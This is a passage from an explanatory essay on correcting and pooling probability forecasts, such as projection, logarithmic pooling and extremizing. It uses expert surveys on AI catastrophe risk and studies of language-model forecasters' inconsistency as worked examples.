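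The corrected pair may also be hard to believe. Giving 5% to both outcomes leaves no chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people but not everyone. Projection has this effect on any nested pair in the wrong order, because the two probabilities are equal in the nearest coherent pair. The theorem shows only that 5% and 5% beats 6% and 4%, not that the forecaster would choose it.

Projection also does badly if the forecaster misread the wider question as excluding extinction. The wider figure should then be 10%, but projection raises it only to 5% and moves the extinction figure away from what the forecaster believes.

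### Very small probabilities

Squared error gives little weight to contradictions between very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives 51% to an outcome and 50% to a wider one that includes it, while another gives 1% to AI extinction and 0.001% to any AI catastrophe. The second forecaster rates extinction a thousand times as likely as a category that includes it. But both pairs are out of order by about one percentage point, so both have a squared distance from coherence of about 0.00005.

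A logarithmic measure distinguishes the two cases. It adds up D(new, old) for every corrected answer, where D is the formula used in the previous section to measure how much an early sign would change a forecast.

| Narrower and wider outcome | Squared distance | Logarithmic distance | Corrected by squares | Corrected by logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% and 50% | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 50.5% for both | 50.5% for both |
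| 1% and 0.001% | 0.00005 | 0.0094 | 0.5% for both | 0.03% for both |

The second contradiction is now 94 times the size of the first. The correction changes too, because using logarithms moves the answers toward the smaller number. The result of 0.03% is probably closer to the forecaster's view if they entered 1% only because it seemed like the smallest respectable answer, but 0.5% is probably closer if the 0.001% was the careless answer. A zero is a bigger problem, because a logarithmic correction can't raise it. Someone who gives 1% to extinction and 0% to any catastrophe ends up with 0% for both.

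Even a logarithmic measure needs a suitable cutoff. The distance in the table is the same as the guaranteed profit that Paleka and colleagues use, and 0.0094 is just below the 0.01 they count as a failure. If both probabilities in a nested pair are below 0.99%, the distance can never reach 0.01, however far apart they are. For questions about extinction, it would be safer to report the ratio of the two probabilities as well, and to flag anyone who gives the narrower outcome, say, twice the probability of the wider one.

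The choice of formula also matters for a partition. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities for four outcomes, which cover whether and how AI kills over 10% of people, add up to 106% instead of 100%.

| Outcome | Answer | Squares | Logarithms | Dividing by the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse only | 6% | 4.5% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Loss of control only | 8% | 6.5% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Both | 2% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
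| Neither | 90% | 88.5% | 87.4% | 84.9% |
| Any catastrophe | 16% | 11.5% | 12.6% | 15.1% |

The least-squares correction subtracts 1.5 points from every answer, which lowers "both" from 2% to 0.5% but "neither" only from 90% to 88.5%. Dividing by the total shrinks every answer by the same proportion. All three corrections give coherent probabilities, but the resulting probability of a catastrophe ranges from 11.5% to 15.1%, so researchers who correct survey answers should report which formula they used.

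### Asking the forecaster to revise

A formula can't be used to work out why the answers conflict, but the forecaster may know. In their survey of early signs, McCaslin and colleagues asked people to fix such conflicts themselves. The right correction depends on the reason for the conflict. Someone who sees that they gave 6% to extinction and 4% to a wider catastrophe might say that the 4% was a typing error, that they misread the question, or that they had thought about extinction for much longer than about the wider outcome.

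Revision, however, takes more of the respondents' time, and it is impossible for anonymous answers from a survey published years ago. People may also change whichever number is easier to change, just to make the warning go away. The best procedure is probably to ask the linked questions far apart, save the first answers, and only then point out any conflict and ask for new numbers and a reason for the change. Analysts can then see how often people contradicted themselves, and can use questions that resolve soon to test whether the revised answers are more accurate.

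### Intelligence analysts and the limits of correction

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested using a formula to correct the answers of 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts had to work out which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew how common each tribe was and how often its members had each of 12 features, such as speaking a certain language. Half used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a standard intelligence method in which analysts rate how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis.

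The man had to belong to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. Their total averaged 177% among analysts who used the method and 154% among the others, even though the four questions came one after another. When the analysts judged only whether the man was from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two probabilities added up to about 100%. Support theory predicts both results.

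Mandel and colleagues compared the answers with probabilities they had calculated from the evidence. The average error was 23 percentage points. Projection cut it to 15 points, and averaging all 50 corrected sets cut it further to 9. Before any averaging across people, dividing each answer by the total worked slightly better than projection, with an average error of 13 points.

The researchers also tested projection on random answers, and it reduced their average error from 33 points to 21, or by 36%, about the same proportion as for the analysts. Most of the analysts' improvement therefore came from bringing inflated totals down to 100%, which reduces error even when the numbers contain no information. Correction may also reduce the error in a long list of AI catastrophes with an inflated total, but it can't show which of the catastrophes are more likely.

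### People who skip questions

Surveys often ask each person only some of the questions, so each person's answers may be consistent even if the group's combined answers contradict each other. Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed the coherent approximation principle in 2006 to solve this problem. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) traces it to the idea of "minimal mutilation", which means changing the experts' answers as little as possible to get one coherent set for the whole group.

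*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd, Osherson and two colleagues, 2008) introduced a fast version. It keeps the simplicity of averaging but lets experts contradict themselves and choose which questions to answer. In tests on real forecasts, including some about sports and the economy, it was competitive with rival methods.

The same idea could be applied to ESPAI's contradictory 2023 means for loss of control (19.4%) and any cause (16.2%). If every answer counts equally, the nearest coherent pair is

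(661 × 19.4% + 1,321 × 16.2%) / 1,982 ≈ 17.3% for both.

This is coherent, but it implies that AI can destroy or disempower humanity only through loss of control. Few of the researchers would agree. If many of them misread the loss-of-control question as a conditional one, discarding those answers would be better than averaging them in.

### Giving contradictory forecasters less weight

A third response is to keep everyone's corrected answers but rely more on people who needed little correction. Mandel and colleagues gave each analyst a weight of e^(−5d), where d is the distance between the original and corrected answers, with probabilities written as decimals. An analyst who gave each of the four tribes a 50% chance would have had a distance of 0.5, and so about 8% of the weight of a fully coherent analyst. In their study, this weighting did slightly worse than a plain average.

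It has done better elsewhere. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* applied a similar method to nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, from about 16,000 people, and found that weighting improved accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues also reported substantial gains in 2013, in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*. They asked 58 students for the probabilities of four linked statements on each of 60 topics, for example that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that it was one of the two. Thirty of the students saw linked statements separated by all the other topics, and 28 saw them in a row.

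*The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues) reanalyzed these answers and found that weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4%, compared with a plain average of the corrected answers. Weighting helped more when the linked statements were far apart, because consistency was then more likely to come from knowing the answer. Students who saw the statements together could keep their answers consistent by doing the arithmetic, even if they knew nothing about the moon landing.

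Collins and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment in which 2,858 people estimated probabilities about two species of turtle from statistics they had been given. Weighting by coherence reduced the error by up to 38.0%. The correct answers followed from the statistics by Bayes' theorem, so, as expected, people who obeyed the rules of probability were more accurate. However, four people answered 50% to everything, which made their answers perfectly coherent but wrong by about 25 points on average. In large groups with strong weighting, these people sometimes made the combined estimate less accurate.

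### Does coherence predict accuracy?

Coherence predicts accuracy in some settings, but the evidence is patchy. Early studies found no consistent relationship, though Collins and colleagues argue that they were too small to detect one. Later studies found that superforecasters are more coherent than other forecasters, and that coherent people were better at predicting a baseball championship. But coherence on one subject is a weak predictor of accuracy on another. When Collins and colleagues weighted students by their coherence on the other 59 topics, accuracy improved slightly and inconsistently if the linked statements were far apart, and hardly at all if they were together.

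Neither explanation for the gains applies well to AI catastrophe. Nobody knows the answer the way some students knew who first walked on the moon, or can calculate it from given statistics as people could with the turtles.

Weighting could also bias the result toward low forecasts. Suppose Ana gives 0.02% to AI extinction and 0.01% to any AI catastrophe, while Ben gives 20% and 10%. Both consider the narrower outcome twice as likely as the wider one. Projection gives Ana 0.015% for both outcomes and Ben 15%, and a plain average of the two is 7.5%. But projection moves Ben's answers a thousand times as far as Ana's, so the weights that Mandel and colleagues used would lower the average to 6.2%. Collins and colleagues also tried a stronger version, with 100 in place of the 5, which would lower it to 0.03%. A logarithmic distance would reduce this bias but not remove it. When people's answers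 differ by factors of thousands, it seems safer not to weight by coherence.

### Contradictions in language models' forecasts

Language models are easier to study than people because they can answer thousands of linked questions without remembering their earlier answers. Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight models from 2024, mostly on 5,000 sets of linked questions each. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the complement check on over half the sets.

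More coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but the relationship varied by check. The best predictor of accuracy was whether conditional probabilities matched joint ones. Failures on that check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting platforms, and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the check that the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models with larger contradictions were, if anything, more accurate. This may be because a model can pass the complement check without knowing anything, by always answering 50%. General ability probably doesn't fully explain the link between coherence and accuracy, because the models' errors on a general knowledge test predicted their Brier scores less well than the conditional probability check did (0.55 and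 0.38).

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates a linked question, corrects both answers, and returns the corrected answer to the original question. It became more coherent on the kind of check they used for the correction, but not reliably on others, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve. The theorem guarantees a better total score over both questions, but the forecaster was scored only on the original one, so this result doesn't contradict it.

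Two years later, Yuan and colleagues found the same problem in newer models. They gave GPT-5.1 access to web search and asked it 1,587 forecasting questions, plus complements, partitions and nested versions of each one. The model's probabilities for an event and its complement should have summed to 100%, but the sum was typically off by about 22 points. They then trained a smaller model to read GPT-5.1's answers and reasoning for about seven linked questions at a time and produce new probabilities. This second model lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138 (9.3%) and reduced the three measures of contradiction by 82.5% to 90%.

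| Method | Brier score | Complement and partition gaps | Nesting gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Same, with no penalty for contradictions in training | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Same, reading ten answers to one question instead of linked questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Same, without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten answers | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
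| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to remove the contradictions, without the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Projection removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%, and Yuan and colleagues warn that it can make forecasts less accurate. This is consistent with the theorem because projection must have lowered the total squared error in every group of linked questions, while the Brier score in the table covers only the original question in each group, about one in seven. Adjusting that answer to fit the other six can make it less accurate. Projection treats the answers to a question and its complement as equally reliable, but GPT-5.1 was less accurate on the complements (with a Brier score of 0.176) than on the original questions (0.152), even though each pair concerns the same event.

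Yuan and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is the key to improving accuracy and consistency together. Most of the gain in accuracy does disappear without it, but the table gives less support to the idea that resolving contradictions makes forecasts more accurate. The reconciler's Brier score was about as good when training didn't penalize contradictions, and also when the reconciler never saw a linked question. The reconciler seems to have learned to weigh evidence better and, separately, to keep its answers consistent.

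The last row gives a reason for caution about asking forecasters to revise their answers. GPT-5.1 was shown its conflicting numbers and the rules they broke, but not its original reasons for them. Its revised numbers were perfectly coherent but less accurate than the originals. People may do better, but a survey that returns answers for revision should probably show respondents their original written reasons as well as their numbers.

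Training a reconciler requires questions whose outcomes are known. A reconciler trained on elections and share prices would probably still make forecasts of AI catastrophe more consistent, but no one knows whether it would also make them more accurate.

### Markets with linked prices

A prediction market can prevent contradictions. In an ordinary market, separate traders set the price of each outcome, and the prices stay consistent only if someone trades to profit from any inconsistencies. The economist Robin Hanson designed a combinatorial market, in which an automated market maker keeps a probability for every elementary outcome. It prices any other outcome by adding the probabilities of the elementary outcomes that make it up, so the prices are always coherent.

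Suppose the market maker assigns 5% to AI killing everyone, 11% to AI killing over 10% of people but not everyone, and 84% to neither. The price of "AI kills over 10% of people" is the sum of the first two, 16%. If a trader raises the probability that AI kills everyone to 10%, the market maker shrinks the other two probabilities in proportion, to 10.4% and 79.6%, and the price of "AI kills over 10% of people" automatically rises to 20.4%. Under Hanson's logarithmic rule with a $100 subsidy, the trader gains $100 × ln(10/5) = $69 if AI kills everyone, and otherwise loses $100 × ln(95/90) = $5.

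The size of the table is a practical problem. Every new yes-or-no question doubles the number of cells, so 30 questions need over a billion. Designers can reduce the number by assuming that some questions are independent, but then the market's prices can't reflect any link between those risks.

For extinction, the payments are a bigger problem, because nobody would be left to receive the $69. The trader loses $5 in every future where they survive. A trader who instead lowers the price of extinction from 5% to 0.1% gains $5 in all of those futures. People who care only about money would therefore drive the price toward zero even if they thought extinction was likely.

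The price of a ticket on "AI kills over 10% of people" would be wrong too, because the ticket is worth something only if the buyer survives. With the original figures, traders would value it at 11 / 95 = 11.6% instead of 16%, and perhaps less if they expected money to be of little use after such a disaster. Linking the prices doesn't fix this, since they can be coherent and still all be too low.

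Markets are more useful for early signs and smaller disasters, which leave most traders alive and banks open. People can also bet on extinction if the person who expects it is paid $100 now and repays a larger sum later if humanity is still around. At a 10% risk, the fair repayment is $111 before interest, and at a 1% risk it is $101. The difference is only about two and a half years' interest at 4%, so the terms of a bet running to 2100 would depend much more on interest rates and the borrower's trustworthiness than on the risk of extinction.

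## Combining many people's forecasts of linked outcomes

A prediction market turns many traders' opinions into one price, but survey researchers have to choose a formula for combining answers. The usual ones are the median, the average of the probabilities (linear pooling) and the geometric mean of the odds (odds pooling). The choice matters most for rare outcomes on which people disagree widely. Converting the 156 nonzero XPT answers on AI extinction by 2100 into a risk per year gives a median of 0.013%, an odds-pooled figure of 0.0055% and a mean of 0.12%, which is 22 times the odds-pooled figure.

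The formula also affects coherence. Even if no respondent contradicts themselves, the group's combined numbers can still conflict.

### What medians preserve

If the same people forecast two nested outcomes, and each person's forecasts are coherent, the median for the wider outcome will be at least as high as the median for the narrower one. This is because at least half of the group give the narrower outcome a probability at or above its median, and those people must give the wider outcome at least as high a probability. If different people answer the two questions, as in ESPAI, the medians can be in the wrong order.

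The medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for their union, though, which may be one reason why the XPT's medians for separate causes fell short of the total. Adding medians can even hide a risk completely. For example, three forecasters might give two mutually exclusive causes probabilities of 10% and 0%, 0% and 10%, and 0% and 0%. Each cause then has a median of 0%, but the union has a median of 10%.

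Subtracting medians can also mislead, because the difference between two medians may not equal the median of the individual differences. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median XPT expert gave catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance and extinction a 6% chance. These figures don't show that the typical expert gave 14% to a catastrophe short of extinction. Three experts who gave the two outcomes 20% and 19%, 40% and 6%, and 7% and 2% would produce the same medians, but their median for a catastrophe short of extinction would be 5%.

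### Averaging probabilities or odds

Suppose two forecasters divide the future into extinction caused by AI, permanent disempowerment without extinction, and neither. Their odds for extinction are 1/99 and 20/80. The geometric mean of these odds is √(1/99 × 20/80) ≈ 0.050, which corresponds to a probability of 0.050 / 1.050 ≈ 4.8%.

| | Extinction | Disempowerment only | Neither | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
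| First forecaster | 1% | 9% | 90% | 100% |
| Second forecaster | 20% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Linear pooling | 10.5% | 14.5% | 75% | 100% |
| Odds pooling, one outcome at a time | 4.8% | 13.6% | 78.6% | 97% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 4.9% | 14.7% | 80.4% | 100% |

Linear pooling keeps the total at 100%, but odds pooling reduces it to 97%. The usual fix is logarithmic pooling (also called geometric pooling), which takes the geometric mean of the probabilities in each cell, then divides each mean by the sum of the means. With only two cells, it gives the same answer as odds pooling.

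*Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that rescaling the pooled probabilities to sum to 100% makes each one depend on which other questions the survey asked. In its example, three experts consider three outcomes, and each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. Odds pooling gives each outcome 32.5%. Rescaling raises this to 33.3%, so the probability of the first outcome rises only because the survey also asked about the other two.

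Splitting an outcome into parts can lower its probability under logarithmic pooling but never raise it, because the geometric means of the parts add up to at most the geometric mean of the whole. In the table, extinction and disempowerment together get 19.6%. If the survey had asked about them as a single outcome, the forecasters would have answered 10% and 40%, and the pooled figure would have been 21.4%. A long list of catastrophes tends to raise the total that each person gives, but logarithmic pooling pushes the combined total down.

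Logarithmic pooling can even change a probability that everyone agrees on. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* (2025), Rodrigo and Stefan both give a 50% chance to a dry day, but one gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, while the other gives the reverse. Logarithmic pooling over the three outcomes puts the chance of a dry day at 51.5%.

### McConway's theorem

In 1981, McConway proved that linear pooling is essentially the only rule whose answer for an outcome doesn't depend on how the survey divides the rest. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain that this property amounts to using only people's probabilities for the outcome itself. The theorem also requires that:

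- there are at least three elementary outcomes;
- the rule gives a coherent result for every possible set of coherent forecasts;
- if everyone gives the same probabilities, the rule returns those probabilities.

Without the last condition, the rule could also mix in a fixed distribution that none of the forecasters supplied. The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two elementary outcomes, so odds pooling causes no problems on a single yes-or-no question.

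Linear pooling can give some people more weight than others, but each person's weight has to be the same for every outcome, or the pooled probabilities may not add up to 100%. Biologists therefore can't get extra weight only on pathogens. Suppose a biologist gives 10% to a catastrophe from pathogens, 2% to one from other causes and 88% to neither, while a computer scientist gives 2%, 10% and 88%. If each gets 90% of the weight on their own subject, each kind of catastrophe gets a pooled probability of 9.2%. With the 88% for neither, the total is 106.4%.

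Dietrich and List give two practical arguments for a rule of this kind. A committee can deal with one outcome at a time, and nobody can change the result for one outcome by adding others to the list. But they doubt that the rule makes sense for artificial combinations such as "snow or wind", where the group's probability could reasonably depend on what people think about snow and wind separately.

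### What averaging loses

Under linear pooling, however, a conditional probability can depend on whether the forecasts are averaged before or after it is calculated. For example, the first forecaster's figures imply a 10% chance (1 / 10) of extinction given that either extinction or disempowerment happens, and the second's imply 50% (20 / 40). The average of these is 30%, but the averaged probabilities imply 42% (10.5 / 25). Logarithmic pooling gives 25% in either order.

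When forecasters learn something new, logarithmic pooling gives the same result whether they update their forecasts before or after pooling, but linear pooling usually doesn't. Madansky proved in 1964 that, for two forecasters, the order doesn't matter in linear pooling only if one of them has all the weight, they agree on how likely the evidence was, or they agree on the probability of the outcome given the evidence.

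The case for linear pooling is that the weights should change when evidence arrives. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine two equally good judges of horses, Daniel and Fang. Daniel thought that Sugar probably won yesterday's race, and Fang thought that she probably lost. When they learn that she won, Daniel has the better record, so his opinion about today's race deserves more weight. Raiffa showed in 1968 that linear pooling makes this adjustment by multiplying each person's weight by the probability they gave to the evidence. In the AI example, the second forecaster gave four times as much probability to a catastrophe (40% against 10%), so the weights become 20% and 80%, and the conditional probability is 20% × 10% + 80% × 50% = 42%.

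Dietrich and List point out, however, that if the order of pooling and updating matters, someone who controls when the group gets information can influence its opinion. They consider logarithmic pooling suitable for people who have the same evidence but interpret it differently.

Reweighting is especially important for chains of steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and one of two forecasters gives each step a 90% probability while the other gives each step 10%.

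| | Step 1 | Step 2 given step 1 | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 41% |

Suppose one forecaster gives step 1 a 90% chance and step 2 a 90% chance if step 1 happens, while a second forecaster gives 10% for each. Their average probability that both steps happen is 41%, but multiplying their averages for each step gives 50% × 50% = 25%. The error is in the 50% for step 2, which weights the forecasters equally. If step 1 happens, the first forecaster should get 90% of the weight and the second 10%, because the first gave step 1 nine times the probability. The pooled probability of step 2 given step 1 is therefore 90% × 90% + 10% × 10% = 82%, and 50% × 82% = 41%.

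Analysts should multiply each person's probabilities for the steps first, then average the products. Multiplying the average probabilities for each step, as Bates did in one of the calculations for "Dissolving AI Risk", gives too low a result if the same people are pessimistic about every step.

The example also shows that linear pooling doesn't preserve independence. Both forecasters think that step 1 has no bearing on step 2, yet in the pooled forecast the chance of step 2 rises from 50% to 82% if step 1 happens. Logarithmic pooling gives each of the four combinations of steps 25%, which keeps the steps independent. But it can also fail to preserve independence if the survey divides the combinations further, for example by whether anyone survives. Dietrich and List doubt that a group should always preserve independence, and think doing so matters mainly when the independence reflects how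 the causes work. The link between the steps seems reasonable here, because it comes from not knowing which forecaster to believe.

### Which rule is more accurate

Supporters of odds pooling argue that averages barely reflect how low a very low forecast is. Adamczewski illustrates this with two pairs of forecasts, 10% with 1% and 10% with 0.1%. The average barely changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%, while odds pooling gives 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second. This greater sensitivity is an advantage if the person who gave 0.1% had good reasons, but a disadvantage if they were overconfident.

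Evidence from questions with known answers mostly favors odds pooling. Satopää and colleagues compared several rules in 2014, using forecasts by 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. Odds pooling had a better Brier score (average squared error) than the mean or the median. A 1978 experiment with 11 groups of four people found little difference, but it used trivia questions on which the probabilities ranged only from 5% to 95%.

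A comparison on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus came out the same way. Lower scores are better.

| Rule | Brier score, equal weights | Brier score, more weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Odds pooling | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |

Odds pooling did better in both columns, though giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the rule. Part of its lead may come from its tendency to produce probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than averaging does, which helps if the forecasters are too cautious, as Metaculus users were before 2020. With the best adjustment for caution applied to each rule, the Brier scores were identical. Odds pooling stayed ahead only on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

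The case for the mean is strongest when a few forecasters give much higher probabilities than the rest. Suppose nine people give extinction 0.1% and one gives it 50%. The mean is 5.09%, the median is 0.1% and odds pooling gives 0.2%. If one of the ten is right and nobody knows which, the law of total probability requires the mean. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this argument and adds that a single unreliable person can have an unlimited effect on the odds-pooled result. If one of the nine changes their answer from 0.1% to 1 in a trillion, the mean falls only to 5.08%, but the odds-pooled result falls by a factor of eight.

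A commenter on that essay replied with the example of a lottery. If nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10, the average is 1%, which makes the tickets look like a bargain. Another commenter gave an example in which the tenth person should be trusted. Ten people forecast whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine estimate the odds from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up and finds that every known variant of the COVID-19 virus has it. The ten forecasts are the same in both examples, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can give the right answer in both.

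Theory doesn't settle whether averaging or odds pooling is better either. Pettigrew's *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions* (2022) uses the fact that the squared error of an average forecast is always lower than the forecasters' average squared error, unless they all agree. For extinction forecasts of 1% and 20%, averaging lowers the squared error by 0.009 whether or not extinction happens. Odds pooling has a matching guarantee for the logarithmic score, which it improves by 0.068 in both cases. These guarantees show that each rule is better than choosing a forecaster at random, but they don't compare the two rules with each other.

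Another option is to keep everyone's forecasts as a set instead of choosing a single number. Of the methods Elkin and Pettigrew survey, only this one satisfies all seven of the conditions they consider for a pooling rule. For the two forecasters in the first table, the probability of extinction would then range from 1% to 20%. The range shows the disagreement, but one careless or dishonest answer can make it too wide to be useful.

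### Extremizing

An extremized version of odds pooling was the most accurate method in the study by Satopää and colleagues. Extremizing means raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one, which moves the probability away from 50%. With a power of 2, odds of 1 to 3 (25%) become 1 to 9 (10%).

People often have different evidence. If several experts each reach 90% from separate evidence, someone who had all of it would be more confident than any of them. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves that averaging their probabilities therefore gives an underconfident forecast.

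But evidence should move a forecast away from its starting point, which may not be 50%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example. Two experts start at 50%, find independent evidence, and both end up at 25%. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against the outcome, which combines to 9 to 1, so the combined probability should be 10%. If they had both started at 10% and risen to 25%, their evidence would favor the outcome, and the combined probability should be 50%. Extremizing with a power of 2 gives 10% in both cases. Many people presumably start well below 50% for an AI catastrophe, so extremizing could push the combined forecast in the wrong direction.

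The right power is also uncertain. *Aggregating forecasts* reports that the best value in Satopää and colleagues' data was between 1.161 and 3.921. Applied to a pooled probability of 5%, those powers give 3.2% and about 0.001%.

Even on ordinary questions, the results have been inconsistent. On Metaculus, a power of 2.5 made the logarithmic score worse, while a power of 1.5 improved it on recent questions. Some power would nearly always have improved past forecasts, but it will improve future ones only if the forecasters stay as cautious as they were. Metaculus users became much less cautious after 2020.

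### From ordinary questions to rare catastrophes

None of this evidence tests the rules on probabilities as low as the 0.38% that the median superforecaster in the XPT gave for AI extinction. The Metaculus comparison used forecasts from 1% to 99%. If all the forecasts are between 10% and 90%, averaging probabilities and pooling odds typically give results within three percentage points of each other. The ranking in the table therefore comes mostly from questions where the choice of rule makes little difference.

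A better test would use resolved questions on which most people gave a very low probability and a few gave a high one. If nine people answer 0.1% and one answers 50%, the mean is 5.1%, while odds pooling gives 0.2%. Among a hundred such questions, about five of the events should happen if the mean is right, and probably none if odds pooling is right. The result would still apply to AI catastrophe only if the few worried forecasters were about as reliable on that subject as on the others.

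The best way to combine forecasts also depends on why people disagree. On an election question, some people may have seen a newer poll. The XPT's participants exchanged arguments about AI for months and still disagreed, which suggests that missing information explained only a small part of their disagreement. That weakens the case for extremizing. It also makes the task look more like choosing among a few views of the world, one of which is roughly right, which favors taking the mean. But the views may not be equally plausible, and a plain average gives a view more weight if more of its supporters were invited.

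The mean has another advantage for spending decisions, because expected deaths are proportional to the probability. The median better describes what a typical respondent believes. A survey should report both, along with the individual answers.

### Correcting before or after pooling

If some respondents contradict themselves, analysts can correct each person's answers and then pool them, or pool first and correct the result. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) shows when the order matters. In one example, flu expert Amira assigns 50% to a pandemic and 10% to no pandemic, while a second expert, Benito, assigns 20% and 60%. The table shows the final probability of a pandemic if both experts get equal weight.

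| Correction | Pooling | Correct, then pool | Pool, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Linear | 50% | 50% |
| Dividing by the total | Linear | 54.2% | 50% |
| Least squares | Logarithmic | 50% | 56.3% |
| Dividing by the total | Logarithmic | 56.3% | 56.3% |

Analysts can correct incoforecasts for coherence before or after pooling them and get the same result if they pair least squares with linear pooling, or dividing by the total with logarithmic pooling. Pettigrew proves that, within a broad family of distance measures, these are the only corrections that give each pooling rule this property. An analyst who has chosen one of the rules therefore has a reason to choose the matching correction.

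This result holds for partitions but doesn't extend to nested outcomes. Suppose one forecaster gives 6% to AI killing everyone and 4% to AI killing over 10% of people, and another gives 1% and 9%. Least squares changes the first pair to 5% and 5% and leaves the second unchanged, so the averages after correction are 3% and 7%. Averaging first gives 3.5% and 6.5%, which are already in the right order, so they need no correction and the first forecaster's contradiction goes unnoticed. Correcting each person's forecasts first is safer, because the analyst then has to look at the individual answers.

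A third approach is to have everyone fill in a complete table of elementary outcomes, pool the tables, and calculate everything else from the result. With linear pooling, this gives the same probability for each outcome as averaging the answers about that outcome. It also produces the right conditional probabilities, such as the 82% for step 2. With logarithmic pooling, a complete table is the only way to get coherent results, and those results still depend on how finely the table divides the outcomes.

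Filling in complete tables is a lot of work for respondents. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (Dietrich and List, 2014) suggests pooling only a few basic events and letting those probabilities constrain the rest. It shows that, under various assumptions, this also leads to linear pooling. For instance, a survey could treat misuse and loss of control as basic, though respondents would still have to estimate the overlap.

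### When people answered different questions

Sometimes a person's answers determine the ones they left out. Suppose the second forecaster in the first table gives extinction 20% and disempowerment 20%, but skips "neither". The missing answer must be 60%. Averaging only the entered answers gives 10.5%, 14.5% and 90%, which add up to 115%.

Pettigrew argues that filling in an answer people are already committed to shouldn't change the result, a principle he calls Extension Invariance. Here it means entering 60% and then averaging, which gives 10.5%, 14.5% and 75% as before. Other methods violate the principle:

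| Method | Extinction | Disempowerment only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the 60%, then average | 10.5% | 14.5% | 75% |
| Average the entered answers, then divide by the total | 9.1% | 12.6% | 78.3% |
| Find the coherent set nearest to all the entered answers | 6.75% | 10.75% | 82.5% |

The last row applies the coherent approximation principle of Osherson and Vardi with squared distance. The total risk in that row is 17.5% instead of 25% only because the more worried forecaster left a redundant box blank.

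The answers a person gives usually don't determine the missing ones. Pettigrew suggests filling those in using the distribution with the highest entropy (roughly, the most even one) that fits the person's answers and evidence. This makes some sense when the group has to give a single joint forecast, because it avoids attributing strong opinions to people who didn't express them.

For catastrophes, however, an even split can attribute an alarmingly high probability to someone who never stated it. If someone gives only a 1% probability of extinction, dividing the other 99% evenly between two remaining outcomes gives disempowerment 49.5%. The person's evidence might rule out that figure, but then the analyst has to decide what the evidence implies, so the result is a modeled estimate and the survey should label it as one.

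Bounds require fewer assumptions. Suppose researchers randomly assign half of a large sample to forecast misuse and the other half to forecast loss of control, and the mean forecasts are 6% and 8%. If everyone is coherent, the whole sample's mean probability that at least one of the two occurs is between 8% and 14%, apart from sampling error. If people chose which questions to answer, as in the Delphi study of 24 risks, the bounds hold for the whole panel only if those who skipped a question would have answered it similarly to those who didn't.

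The median forecasts for individual causes give a lower bound on the median forecast for their union, but no useful upper bound. Suppose three people forecast two mutually exclusive causes. The first gives them 100% and 0%, the second 0% and 100%, and the third 0% and 0%. The median for each cause is 0%, but the median for the union is 100%.

The same limits apply to chains of steps. If one random half of the sample gives step 1 an average of 50%, and the other half gives step 2 an average of 50% assuming step 1 happens, the mean probability that both steps happen could be anything from 0% to 50%. It is 25% if people's answers to the two questions are unrelated, and 41% if the sample consists equally of people who would answer 90% twice and people who would answer 10% twice. To estimate the mean, the researchers would need a third group that answers both questions.
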